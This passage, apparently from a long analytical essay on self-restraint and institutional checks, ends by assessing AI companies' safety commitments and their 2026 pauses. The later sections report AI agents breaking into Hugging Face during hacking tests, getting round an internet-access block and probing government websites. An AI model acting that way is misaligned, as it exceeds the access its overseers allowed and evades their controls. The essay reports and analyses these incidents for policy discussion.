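| All technologies | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Technologies worth building | 20 | 80 | 25% |

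The third row is the one that matters for judging restraint, and nobody knows the real numbers.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, has tried to find cases that belong in that row. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for people or organisations that could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it because of harm that would fall mainly on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates for the three cases it had investigated by 2023:

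| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic |

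Each range spans a factor of ten, and a critic could dispute all of them. Even so, the collection makes it hard to argue that people always pursue a technology that promises large gains. AI Impacts also had a longer list of plausible cases it had not yet investigated, including human genetic engineering, CFCs, fracking in some countries and nuclear explosions in construction.

These three cases are weaker evidence of self-restraint, because much of the pressure to stop came from people who would not have profited from going ahead. Opponents of nuclear power built national movements out of local protests, and scientists and environmental groups blocked geoengineering experiments. Ethics boards slowed the vaccine trials, which AI Impacts attributes to the uneven blame that reviewers face. People may blame a board for one volunteer's death, but hardly anyone blames it for deaths that a faster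 trial could have prevented. Stopping was not clearly right, either. If the estimates are even roughly correct, caution about vaccine trials led to a great many deaths.

The collection also cannot show how common restraint is, because AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint and did not count the cases where people gave in to temptation. Korzekwa (2023) writes in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that the project includes actors who merely hesitated or were cautious. That is reasonable for a project about how restraint happens, but hesitation may only delay a technology.

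### The six cases side by side

| Case | What the parties gave up | Who could check | Cost of a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant-DNA pause | A few kinds of experiment for seven months | Colleagues, once results appeared | Disgrace | Held |
| Consensus on embryo editing | Being first, with no end date | Confidants, who kept quiet | Unclear in advance | Broken in 2018 |
| Responsible Care | The cost of polluting less | The firms themselves, then auditors | Almost nothing | Little or no benefit for pollution, fewer accidents |
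| INPO | Independence and the cost of repairs | Rival utilities, an insurer and the NRC | Higher premiums, lost jobs or a shutdown | Largely held |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Weapons of disputed value | Nobody with a right to inspect | A complaint that a veto could block | Secret Soviet violation until about 1992 |
| Montreal Protocol | CFCs, with substitutes on the way | Anyone who sampled the air | Lost trade and aid | Largely held |

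Restraint lasted where people gave up little or gave it up only for a time, where others could detect violations, and where violators stood to lose something important to them. These conditions fit those Ostrom found in villages. But the successful cases tend to have several of these conditions at once, so six cases are too few to tell which mattered most, and someone who chose a different six might have found a weaker pattern.

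The recombinant-DNA pause is an exception because it held without formal penalties. It was also short, and only a small group of scientists had to observe it. The low value of biological weapons did not protect the ban on them, because the two superpowers disagreed about that value. The treatment's low value to patients did not stop He, who wanted to be first. Responsible Care fits the pattern least well. Its members had fewer accidents while almost nobody was checking on them, and neither accidents nor pollution measurably changed when the association sent in auditors.

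## Can formal rules bind the people who make and enforce them?

American nuclear operators restrained themselves partly because a federal agency could close their plants. The Soviet Union got away with breaking the biological weapons ban partly because nobody had a right to inspect its laboratories. Both cases suggest that formal rules can work where promises fail. But if people can't be relied on to restrain themselves, neither can the legislators who write a rule, the inspectors who apply it and the judges who hear appeals. Anyone appointed to watch the inspectors would need watching too. Step 5 of the pessimistic argument relies on this regress.

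### Ambition against ambition

In *Federalist No. 51*, a 1788 essay supporting the proposed US Constitution, James Madison accepted that officials are no better than anyone else. He wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary," and that if angels governed, nobody would need to control them. He proposed dividing power among officials and giving each the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. A senator who blocks a president's nominee out of vanity may then protect the public as well as one who does it on principle.

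Madison's division of power assumes that officials do not depend on the people they are supposed to check. Teaching American History's introduction to *Federalist No. 51* explains that, with a few exceptions, members of one branch should not appoint members of another or set their pay. Madison also assumed that officials would identify with their own branch. Political parties weaken that loyalty, because a senator from the president's party may gain more by helping the president than by defending the Senate. Madison considered elections the main control on government and the division of power a supplement to them.

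### Promises that a well-meaning government breaks

Even a government that wants only what is best for the public may be unable to keep its own rules. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed this with the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, but once people have built houses, it is worth paying to protect them. People foresee this and build. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes a similar case, in which the government promises not to rescue flood victims.

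Suppose a family values a house on the flood plain at 20 more than one elsewhere, and there is an even chance of a flood. A flood would do the family 130 of harm, which the government could prevent by spending 100. If the family expected no help, it would not build, because it would lose 65 on average to gain 20. But after a flood, a humane government will spend 100 to prevent 130 of harm, whatever it promised. The family therefore builds and gains 20, taxpayers pay 50 on average, and society as a whole loses 30.

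The problem in this example arises even though nobody is weak-willed and the government isn't selfish. A law against building on the plain would help, because officials could apply it before there were any victims to pity. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising the result is, since the problem can arise even in a society of identical households. The same problem affects bank regulation and taxation, as Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* explains.

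The best-known application is to inflation. A government can briefly raise employment by letting prices rise faster than people expected when they agreed their wages. The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon gave this argument a simple form in 1983. Let π be inflation in per cent and πᵉ the inflation people expected. With an illustrative value of 4 for the benefit of surprise inflation, the cost to society is

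π² ÷ 2 − 4(π − πᵉ).

Whatever people expect, this cost is lowest when π is 4.

| Cost to society | Government delivers 0% | Government delivers 4% |
|---|---|---|
| **People expect 0%** | 0 | −8 |
| **People expect 4%** | 16 | 8 |

The government does better in both rows by delivering 4% inflation. People know this, so they expect 4%, and the economy ends up with a cost of 8 and no extra employment. If the government could bind itself to 0%, the cost would be 0.

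### Handing the decision to someone else

Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments let a central banker who dislikes inflation more than they do choose the inflation rate. If the banker counts the harm from inflation double, she chooses 2% instead of 4%, and the loss to society falls from 8 to 2. She needs different priorities from a politician's and a job that is hard to take away, but no more willpower. Rogoff warned against choosing someone who cares only about inflation, because she would do too little in a slump.

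Countries that delegated in this way have had lower inflation. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 developed countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and between 7 and 9% in Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Growth and unemployment showed no clear link with independence. Adam Posen objected that a strong financial sector that opposes inflation might produce both low inflation and independent central banks, a possibility that a correlation across 16 countries cannot rule out.

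Bennett McCallum raised a deeper objection in 1995, that delegation only moves the problem, because a government that would break a promise about inflation might also break its promise to leave the central bank alone. The United States is now testing that second promise. Governors of its central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed), serve 14-year terms, and by law a president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump, who wants lower interest rates, tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denies.

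In June 2026 the Supreme Court let Cook keep her job while she fights the case. It also held, by five votes to four, that a president needs a cause to remove a Fed governor, but it gave little detail about what would count as one (Associated Press, *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*, 2026). On the same day, it voted six to three to end this protection for the heads of other independent agencies. *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts based that decision on the separation of powers, Madison's own principle. The same reasoning probably applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close nuclear plants.

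The ruling also lets Trump try again to fire Cook if he gives her notice and a chance to respond. He has set up a committee of three officials from his administration to judge whether there is cause. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of the committee's closed hearing. Cook has refused to attend, and her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

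So far, other people's ambitions have helped protect the Fed. WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026) reports that the Justice Department dropped a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's choice of successor. Powell then stayed on as an ordinary governor, which denied Trump a seat to fill. Democrats won control of the Senate in November, and Hindustan Times' *The Democratic surge will cap Trump's reach at the Fed* notes that they can now block his nominees, leaving him one seat short of a majority on the board.

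The Fed raised interest rates in September 2026 under Kevin Warsh, the chair Trump had chosen. In early December it was expected to raise them again, although Trump was still calling for cuts (The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026)). The delegation of rate decisions to the Fed has therefore held so far, but it might not have if one justice had voted differently.

### Binding oneself or binding others

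In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Jon Elster treated a constitution as a society's way of tying itself to the mast. He largely withdrew the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), because people who write constitutions mostly bind others, such as their rivals, later majorities and future generations, rather than themselves. Elster quotes the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's claim that in politics people only ever try to bind others. Elster considers this an exaggeration, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view.

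The two-term limit on American presidents fits the revised view. A Republican Congress proposed it in 1947, after the Democrat Franklin Roosevelt had won four elections. The amendment exempted the president then in office and set no term limits for members of Congress.

Elster's revision makes the regress look less serious in one respect, because legislators need no self-restraint to restrain a rival, which they often want to do. But the rival has strong reason to undo the rule once in power, and the legislators have strong reason to exempt themselves from it. A society also has no enforcers who are immune to the temptation, as Ulysses's crew were with wax in their ears. David Henderson, an economist, suggests that the US Constitution and the independent judges who enforce it can make a government's promises credible. However, presidents and senators choose those judges, and a government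 may ignore their rulings if nobody will make it obey.

### Governments that judge their own budgets

The fiscal rules of the European Union (EU) are closer to genuine self-binding. In the 1990s its governments agreed to keep their yearly deficits below 3% of gross domestic product (GDP) and their debts below 60%, or at least falling towards it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors their budgets, but the countries' own finance ministers vote in the Council on whether to act against a country. In November 2003 the ministers refused to step up proceedings against Germany and France. In 2016 they agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits, then set both fines at zero.

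The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares countries' budgets with the numerical limits in EU fiscal rules, ignoring the many legal exceptions. The board is an independent body that advises the European Commission, and its secretariat produces the tracker. The four rules tracked cover deficits, debt, spending growth, and the budget balance adjusted for booms and slumps. From 1998 to 2021, countries met these limits in slightly more than half of all cases, counting each rule separately for each country and year.

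| Group of countries | Share of cases in which they complied |
|---|---|
| Sweden, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland | Two thirds or more |
| Portugal, Greece, Italy, France | One third or less |
| All countries with low debt | 67% |
| All countries with very high debt | 33% |

The countries that most needed restraint therefore showed the least, although the causation runs both ways, since years of overspending also build up debt. Some of the compliance took no restraint, because a boom raises tax revenue and shrinks a deficit without any decision by the government. In 2007, just before the financial crisis reached Europe, more than 80% of countries met the deficit and debt rules, but far fewer met the rule that adjusts for booms.

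Some governments also seem to have treated the margin for error as an allowance. From 2011 the Commission tolerated shortfalls of up to 0.5% of GDP on two of the rules, and the average shortfall then drifted towards that figure. But a rule can still influence governments that break it. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2018 that the 3% limit drew deficits towards it and made very large ones less common.

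Countries that had set up an independent national budget watchdog before 2011 complied with the rules about 20 percentage points more often than those that set one up later. In *Enforcement of EU Fiscal Rules*, Larch, Jankovics and Busse studied a 2012 agreement in which 22 countries promised to write automatic corrections into their national arrangements. They found that countries with better-designed correction mechanisms complied more. These findings are correlations, and a government that wants to control its budget is also more likely to accept a watchdog.

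The EU replaced much of this system in 2024 with spending limits tailored to each country. In November 2026 the Commission judged 8 of 17 draft budgets compliant, including those of France, Greece, Italy and Portugal, the four countries with poor records. It judged Finland, which used to do well, to be at risk of non-compliance (The Brussels Times, *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages*, 2026). This reversal may be real or may reflect the new way of counting. The European Fiscal Board had already warned in *The implementation of national medium-term fiscal structural plans* (2026) that the Commission's labels are hard to interpret without further explanation.

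The Commission still sometimes hesitates to enforce the rules. It put off proceedings against Slovenia until autumn 2026, citing uncertainty, although its own forecast and the Slovenian government's both showed a deficit above 3%. The European Fiscal Board has only an advisory role, so it could only criticise the delay as damaging to the rules' credibility, according to *Evropski fiskalni odbor kritičen do odločitve Bruslja glede Slovenije*, by the Slovenian outlet 24ur.

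### Who pays the auditor

Finance ministers who judge one another's budgets have a conflict of interest, since each may need the others' leniency later. Auditors have a similar conflict when the firm they inspect chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether removing that conflict makes auditors more honest. The researchers worked for two years with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluting plants had to hire a private auditor.

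Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, tiny airborne particles that damage the lungs. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false reports placed emissions just below the limit. Honest auditors risked losing clients to more accommodating ones, so even auditors who disliked lying had a strong reason to do it.

The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants and changed how they were audited. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

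Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences in character cannot easily explain the result. Because Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, their experiment cannot show whether the payment, the random assignment or the checks mattered most. The experiment does suggest one reason why outside auditors made no measurable difference to Responsible Care, where member companies hired their own auditors.

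Benjamin Olken (2007) tested government audits of road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. To measure theft, engineers dug into the finished roads, estimated the cost of the materials and labour, and compared this estimate with what the village claimed to have spent. Normally a project had about a 4% chance of an audit, so only a very large penalty could have deterred theft. In randomly chosen villages, Olken announced in advance that an audit was certain. The share of spending that went missing fell from about 28% to 19%.

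The prospect of a government audit reduced theft from the road projects, even though Indonesia had a reputation for corruption and the auditors were not unusually virtuous. Some theft continued, partly because auditors mostly found faulty paperwork, which was rarely enough for a prosecution. When an audit was certain, project leaders' relatives were also more likely to get paid work on the roads, so some officials found another way to benefit.

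Olken also invited more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but on average this did little to reduce the total that went missing. Villagers watched their own wages more closely than the building materials, perhaps because a worker keeps the wages he recovers but shares the benefit of better gravel with the whole village. The audits worked better because auditors were assigned to check the materials.

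### Captured regulators and cheap fines

Rules can also make matters worse, for instance when an industry gains control of them. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs ten million households $1 each per year and gives five firms $2 million each per year. Each firm can afford lobbyists, but no household will spend an afternoon fighting over a dollar. Mancur Olson's theory of groups predicts the same result.

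In one of Stigler's examples, Texas and Louisiana in the 1930s let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Safety cannot explain the difference, because a heavy truck does the same damage to a road wherever its cargo is going.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss accept in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that capture happens, but think scholars diagnose it too readily. A rule that benefits an industry may also benefit the public. They argue that to show capture, a critic must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended and caused the shift. Critics who call AI laws a gift to the largest companies would have to meet the same standard.

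Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may have been an example of weak capture in the 1980s, when it left much of its work to the industry but could still order Peach Bottom to close. The remedy for weak capture is to strengthen the regulator, since abolishing it would remove the protection it still provides. Carpenter and Moss add that industries often use their influence to weaken rules, while Stigler had mainly described firms using rules to keep out competitors.

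Fines can increase the behaviour they are meant to deter, even when the regulator is honest. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied late pickups at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for parents more than ten minutes late. The number of late pickups roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine some weeks later.

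Parents may have felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting until the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy. Suppose a mother would pay 25 shekels for an extra half hour and 30 to avoid feeling guilty. She arrives on time. If a fine of 10 replaces the guilt, she pays it and comes late. A fine of 30 would have kept her punctual, and so would a fine of 10 if she had still felt guilty. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents may have learned from the mild fine that the teachers would do nothing worse.

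The experiment suggests that a penalty smaller than the gain from an offence can be worse than no penalty, at least where people had been restraining themselves without one. But the experiment was small, little was at stake when parents were late, and the results do not show that fines in general increase bad behaviour.

### Does the regress ever stop?

The regress defeats formal rules only if each guard needs a more trustworthy guard behind them. But rules can make self-interested people check one another, so that breaking a rule requires many of them to cooperate. The calculation of lapses among a hundred actors assumed that any one of them could cause the harm alone. Suppose instead that ten officials must all cooperate to break a rule, and that each is 80% likely to go along. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If any one of the same ten officials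 could break the rule alone, a breach would be practically certain.

Rules are even more likely to hold if someone gains by exposing a breach. The official who enforced the grazing rules at Törbel kept half of each fine. Under the American False Claims Act, a private citizen who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of the money the government recovers. Such rewards also tempt people to make false accusations, so someone has to check the accusers too. In Gujarat, the technicians who repeated the auditors' measurements had no stake in what the plants had reported.

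Involving many people is not enough without that incentive. The huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for years, and any insider who exposed it could expect severe punishment. The calculation also fails if all ten officials owe their jobs to the same person, because they may all give in together. So it matters whether a president can dismiss the head of every agency.

When rulers break the rules, someone else must still resist them. The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) argued that rulers obey a constitution when they expect that breaking it would lead enough groups of citizens to resist together. Each group will take that risk only if it expects the others to join, which makes this an assurance game. A constitution helps by defining a breach in advance, so that the groups can recognise when to act together. If its terms are vague, each group may wait for the others.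 The Fed's protection has this weakness, because people who would unite against an open violation may disagree about whether an allegation about a mortgage is sufficient cause for dismissal.

When a check happens also matters. Olken's engineers could measure a road after the theft, and the village could still repair it with better materials. If breaking a rule would cause irreversible harm, the people whose cooperation the breach requires must be able to refuse beforehand. For example, a laboratory could require several independent approvals before an experiment begins.

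## Have AI companies kept their promises of restraint?

AI companies could likewise be required to get outside approval before training or releasing a risky model. So far, most have instead promised to restrain themselves. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which assigned nobody to check whether the companies kept them. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting what the models could do, and protecting the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.)

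### Promises that nobody had to check

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%.

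The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (One version of the paper also gives 22.9%, but that cannot be right. Only five companies scored at all, and none met more than two of the three requirements, so the average is at most 21%.)

These scores measure what companies disclose about their conduct. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't say so publicly gets no credit, though its security team may have good reasons for keeping quiet. Companies that don't generate sound or images also passed automatically on labelling them as AI-generated, which largely explains the 92% average on that measure.

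The study also can't show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for example, but a company with a product to sell would do that anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let a government institute examine their models directly.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies made a promise that required more restraint. Each agreed to define in advance which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level, according to the law firm Freshfields. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, shows that 12 signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025 and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not.

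Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded those 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers chose a deliberately demanding standard, but a company that copied the best practice already in use on each criterion would have scored 54%. (Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.)

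In their frameworks, most companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or that they would act "as appropriate". None scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. A company can hardly break a promise this vague. The companies are in a similar position to the Philippine savers who chose their own penalties, but the savers had to specify an amount.

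xAI shows how a company can avoid even a precise limit. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI had not broken a final commitment, because the thresholds had never got beyond a draft. It had promised to share its test results, however, and Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them.

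### When a promise becomes expensive

Anthropic made one of the clearest promises to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, as Stelling and colleagues note. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace.

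This argument has some force. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a firm that slows down when tied with a rival falls behind without making anyone safer. But Anthropic could foresee competition when it made the pledge, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Richard Holton would ask whether Anthropic had good reason to reconsider or gave way to the pressure that the pledge was meant to withstand. Either way, rivals have learned that Anthropic can withdraw a pledge when keeping it becomes a disadvantage.

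Anthropic at least explained its change. xAI committed in its first framework to having outsiders test its safeguards. In its second, it said only that it "may" give approved testers fuller versions of its publications, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for this change.

Other companies have given themselves similar room to weaken their commitments. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind relies heavily on phrases such as "if deemed necessary", and Meta consults outside experts "where relevant". Several companies measure their own models' risk relative to what competitors have already released, so one reckless release could lower the standard for all of them without any of them having to admit to breaking a promise.

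Conditional promises are not bad in themselves. In an assurance game, where each party prefers to hold back if the others do, they are more believable than unconditional ones. But the parties must be able to check that the others are holding back. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, dismisses Anthropic's June 2026 conditional pledge to slow down as one "that never has to be kept", on the grounds that at least one rival will always refuse. That is too strong, since rivals may agree if they fear the same disaster. But it is a fair criticism of any pledge that lets each company decide for itself whether its rivals have done enough.

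### What companies gave up in 2026

Still, companies held back more in 2026 than their revised policies suggested they would. In July, OpenAI found that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by suspending some of their work.

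| What the company held back | What prompted it | How long it lasted | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos model | The company judged it too dangerous for the public | February to June | No general release |
| Part of OpenAI's training of its latest models | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | OpenAI's account |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Its review after the summer's incidents | Several weeks | Anthropic's account |
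| OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | Agents evading controls | From September until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Planned October release shelved | No release |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | No particular incident, according to the company | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic's account, including a share prospectus |
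| Use of new Anthropic models to improve later ones | Concern about AI speeding up its own development | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier | Anthropic's account |

News agencies gave different accounts of what prompted OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got round a block on internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI stopped work after its systems did something it had not authorised.

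Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. Dario Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

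The faster AI improves, the more progress a company loses by delaying. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the same speedup applies to the postponed work, a six-week delay now loses as much progress as a delay of about 12 weeks would have lost a year earlier. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times gives about 8 to 18 weeks. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits.

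Anthropic and its rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile news commentary. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic would not put further frontier models on general release until it had become better at detecting misuse.

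The 14-day wait addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. During the wait, Anthropic may use the new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. If a company finishes a new frontier model every eight weeks, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capability work for a quarter of the time before its successor arrives. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants American law to require, would keep it out for the whole period. Anthropic's researchers can still use the previous model, so a wait may slow the cycle without stopping it.

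### What the companies meant by pacing

The Washington Post observed that both companies were still releasing advanced models, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The releases were in tension with what the companies had said in September, but they were not a clear breach of it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defined pacing as taking adequate time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm this, not as halting training or technical progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, but Kanchwala's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that he too distinguished pacing from stopping.

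The difficulty is that "adequate time" means whatever the company decides it means. Responsible Care's duty to keep reducing waste had the same weakness.

OpenAI also had conflicting aims. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in September that AI laboratories could not address the risks alone, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control calls for slowdowns*. But the first goal listed in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the same month, includes building an automated AI researcher. OpenAI presents this as a way to work on alignment while keeping people involved, but it could also accelerate the self-improvement that Amodei wanted to slow.

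On 30 November the two companies published new statements within hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait as first steps towards rules he wanted to see in law. He still opposed a pause, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and want every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. Their statement includes no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body.

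Both promises depend on the company recognising the danger in time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objects that Amodei does not explain how he would discover that AI could not be built safely, or why he would then stop. This is a serious gap, because people with a stake in a project tend to underestimate its risks, even when sincere. A promise to stop if a specified test gives a specified result would rely less on the judgement of people who want to continue.

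### Could anyone tell whether they held back?

Customers notice when a company withholds a product, but they may see no sign that it has paused training. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic does not say who checks that its researchers observe the 14-day wait, and it decides for itself which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt.

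Outsiders had one piece of evidence that they did not have to take purely on trust. In October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. According to the blog, the company probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A rule written to protect investors therefore made a voluntary pause more believable.

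OpenAI faces the same problem with its competitors. It says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". A company in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same, but it would have less reason to pause than one in an assurance game.

OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. This could reassure rivals who fear that it is secretly accelerating, the problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But OpenAI would be reporting its own figures, and perplexity is a poor measure of whether a model is safe.

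Embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, could check more. In September, Anthropic committed to admitting them, and OpenAI followed. METR's researchers had been working inside Anthropic since August, and by November they had published the estimate that its models were improving twice as fast, which an outsider could hardly have obtained otherwise. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, the laboratories are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

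In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. He also expects that evaluators will either depend on the industry for their salaries or earn so much less than its employees that they eventually apply for jobs there. The evidence from Gujarat supports part of this objection, since auditors reported pollution more truthfully when the plants no longer chose and paid them. But they were still private auditors, so independence may depend more on who appoints and pays evaluators than on whether they work for the state.

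The White House accord of 29 September improves on the 2023 commitments by adding external auditors, and Amodei welcomed it as advocating steps similar to his own. But the auditors' reports go to a committee of each company's board, and the accord sets no penalty for a board that ignores an unfavourable report. Unless the companies publish the findings, their rivals won't get the reassurance that OpenAI says it lacks.

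### Why did they hold back?

Karpf argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but matters less to him than his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares in November. Amodei announced the training delay 11 days after trading began, and the share price rose 16% that day.

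The rise is weak evidence that investors saw the delay as good publicity. Index funds had to buy the shares at the end of the same day, and investors could already have read about the delay in the prospectus, which listed it as a business risk. A better argument for Karpf's view is that part of the delay protects Anthropic itself. If thieves copied its weights, the company would lose its most valuable property. Responsible Care likewise did more to prevent accidents, which hurt the companies themselves, than to cut pollution.

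Self-interest explains less about Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by doing so. OpenAI likewise shelved a model it had planned to sell. Both companies may have feared lawsuits or a scandal, but those fears did not stop other releases, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

The incidents explain the timing better. Nearly all the measures in the table came after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's were direct responses to things its models had done. Anthropic said that no incident had caused its training delay, but in September Amodei had given two reasons for pacing: that attack, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Responsible Care and INPO also followed accidents, so it would not be unusual if an incident had made AI companies more cautious.

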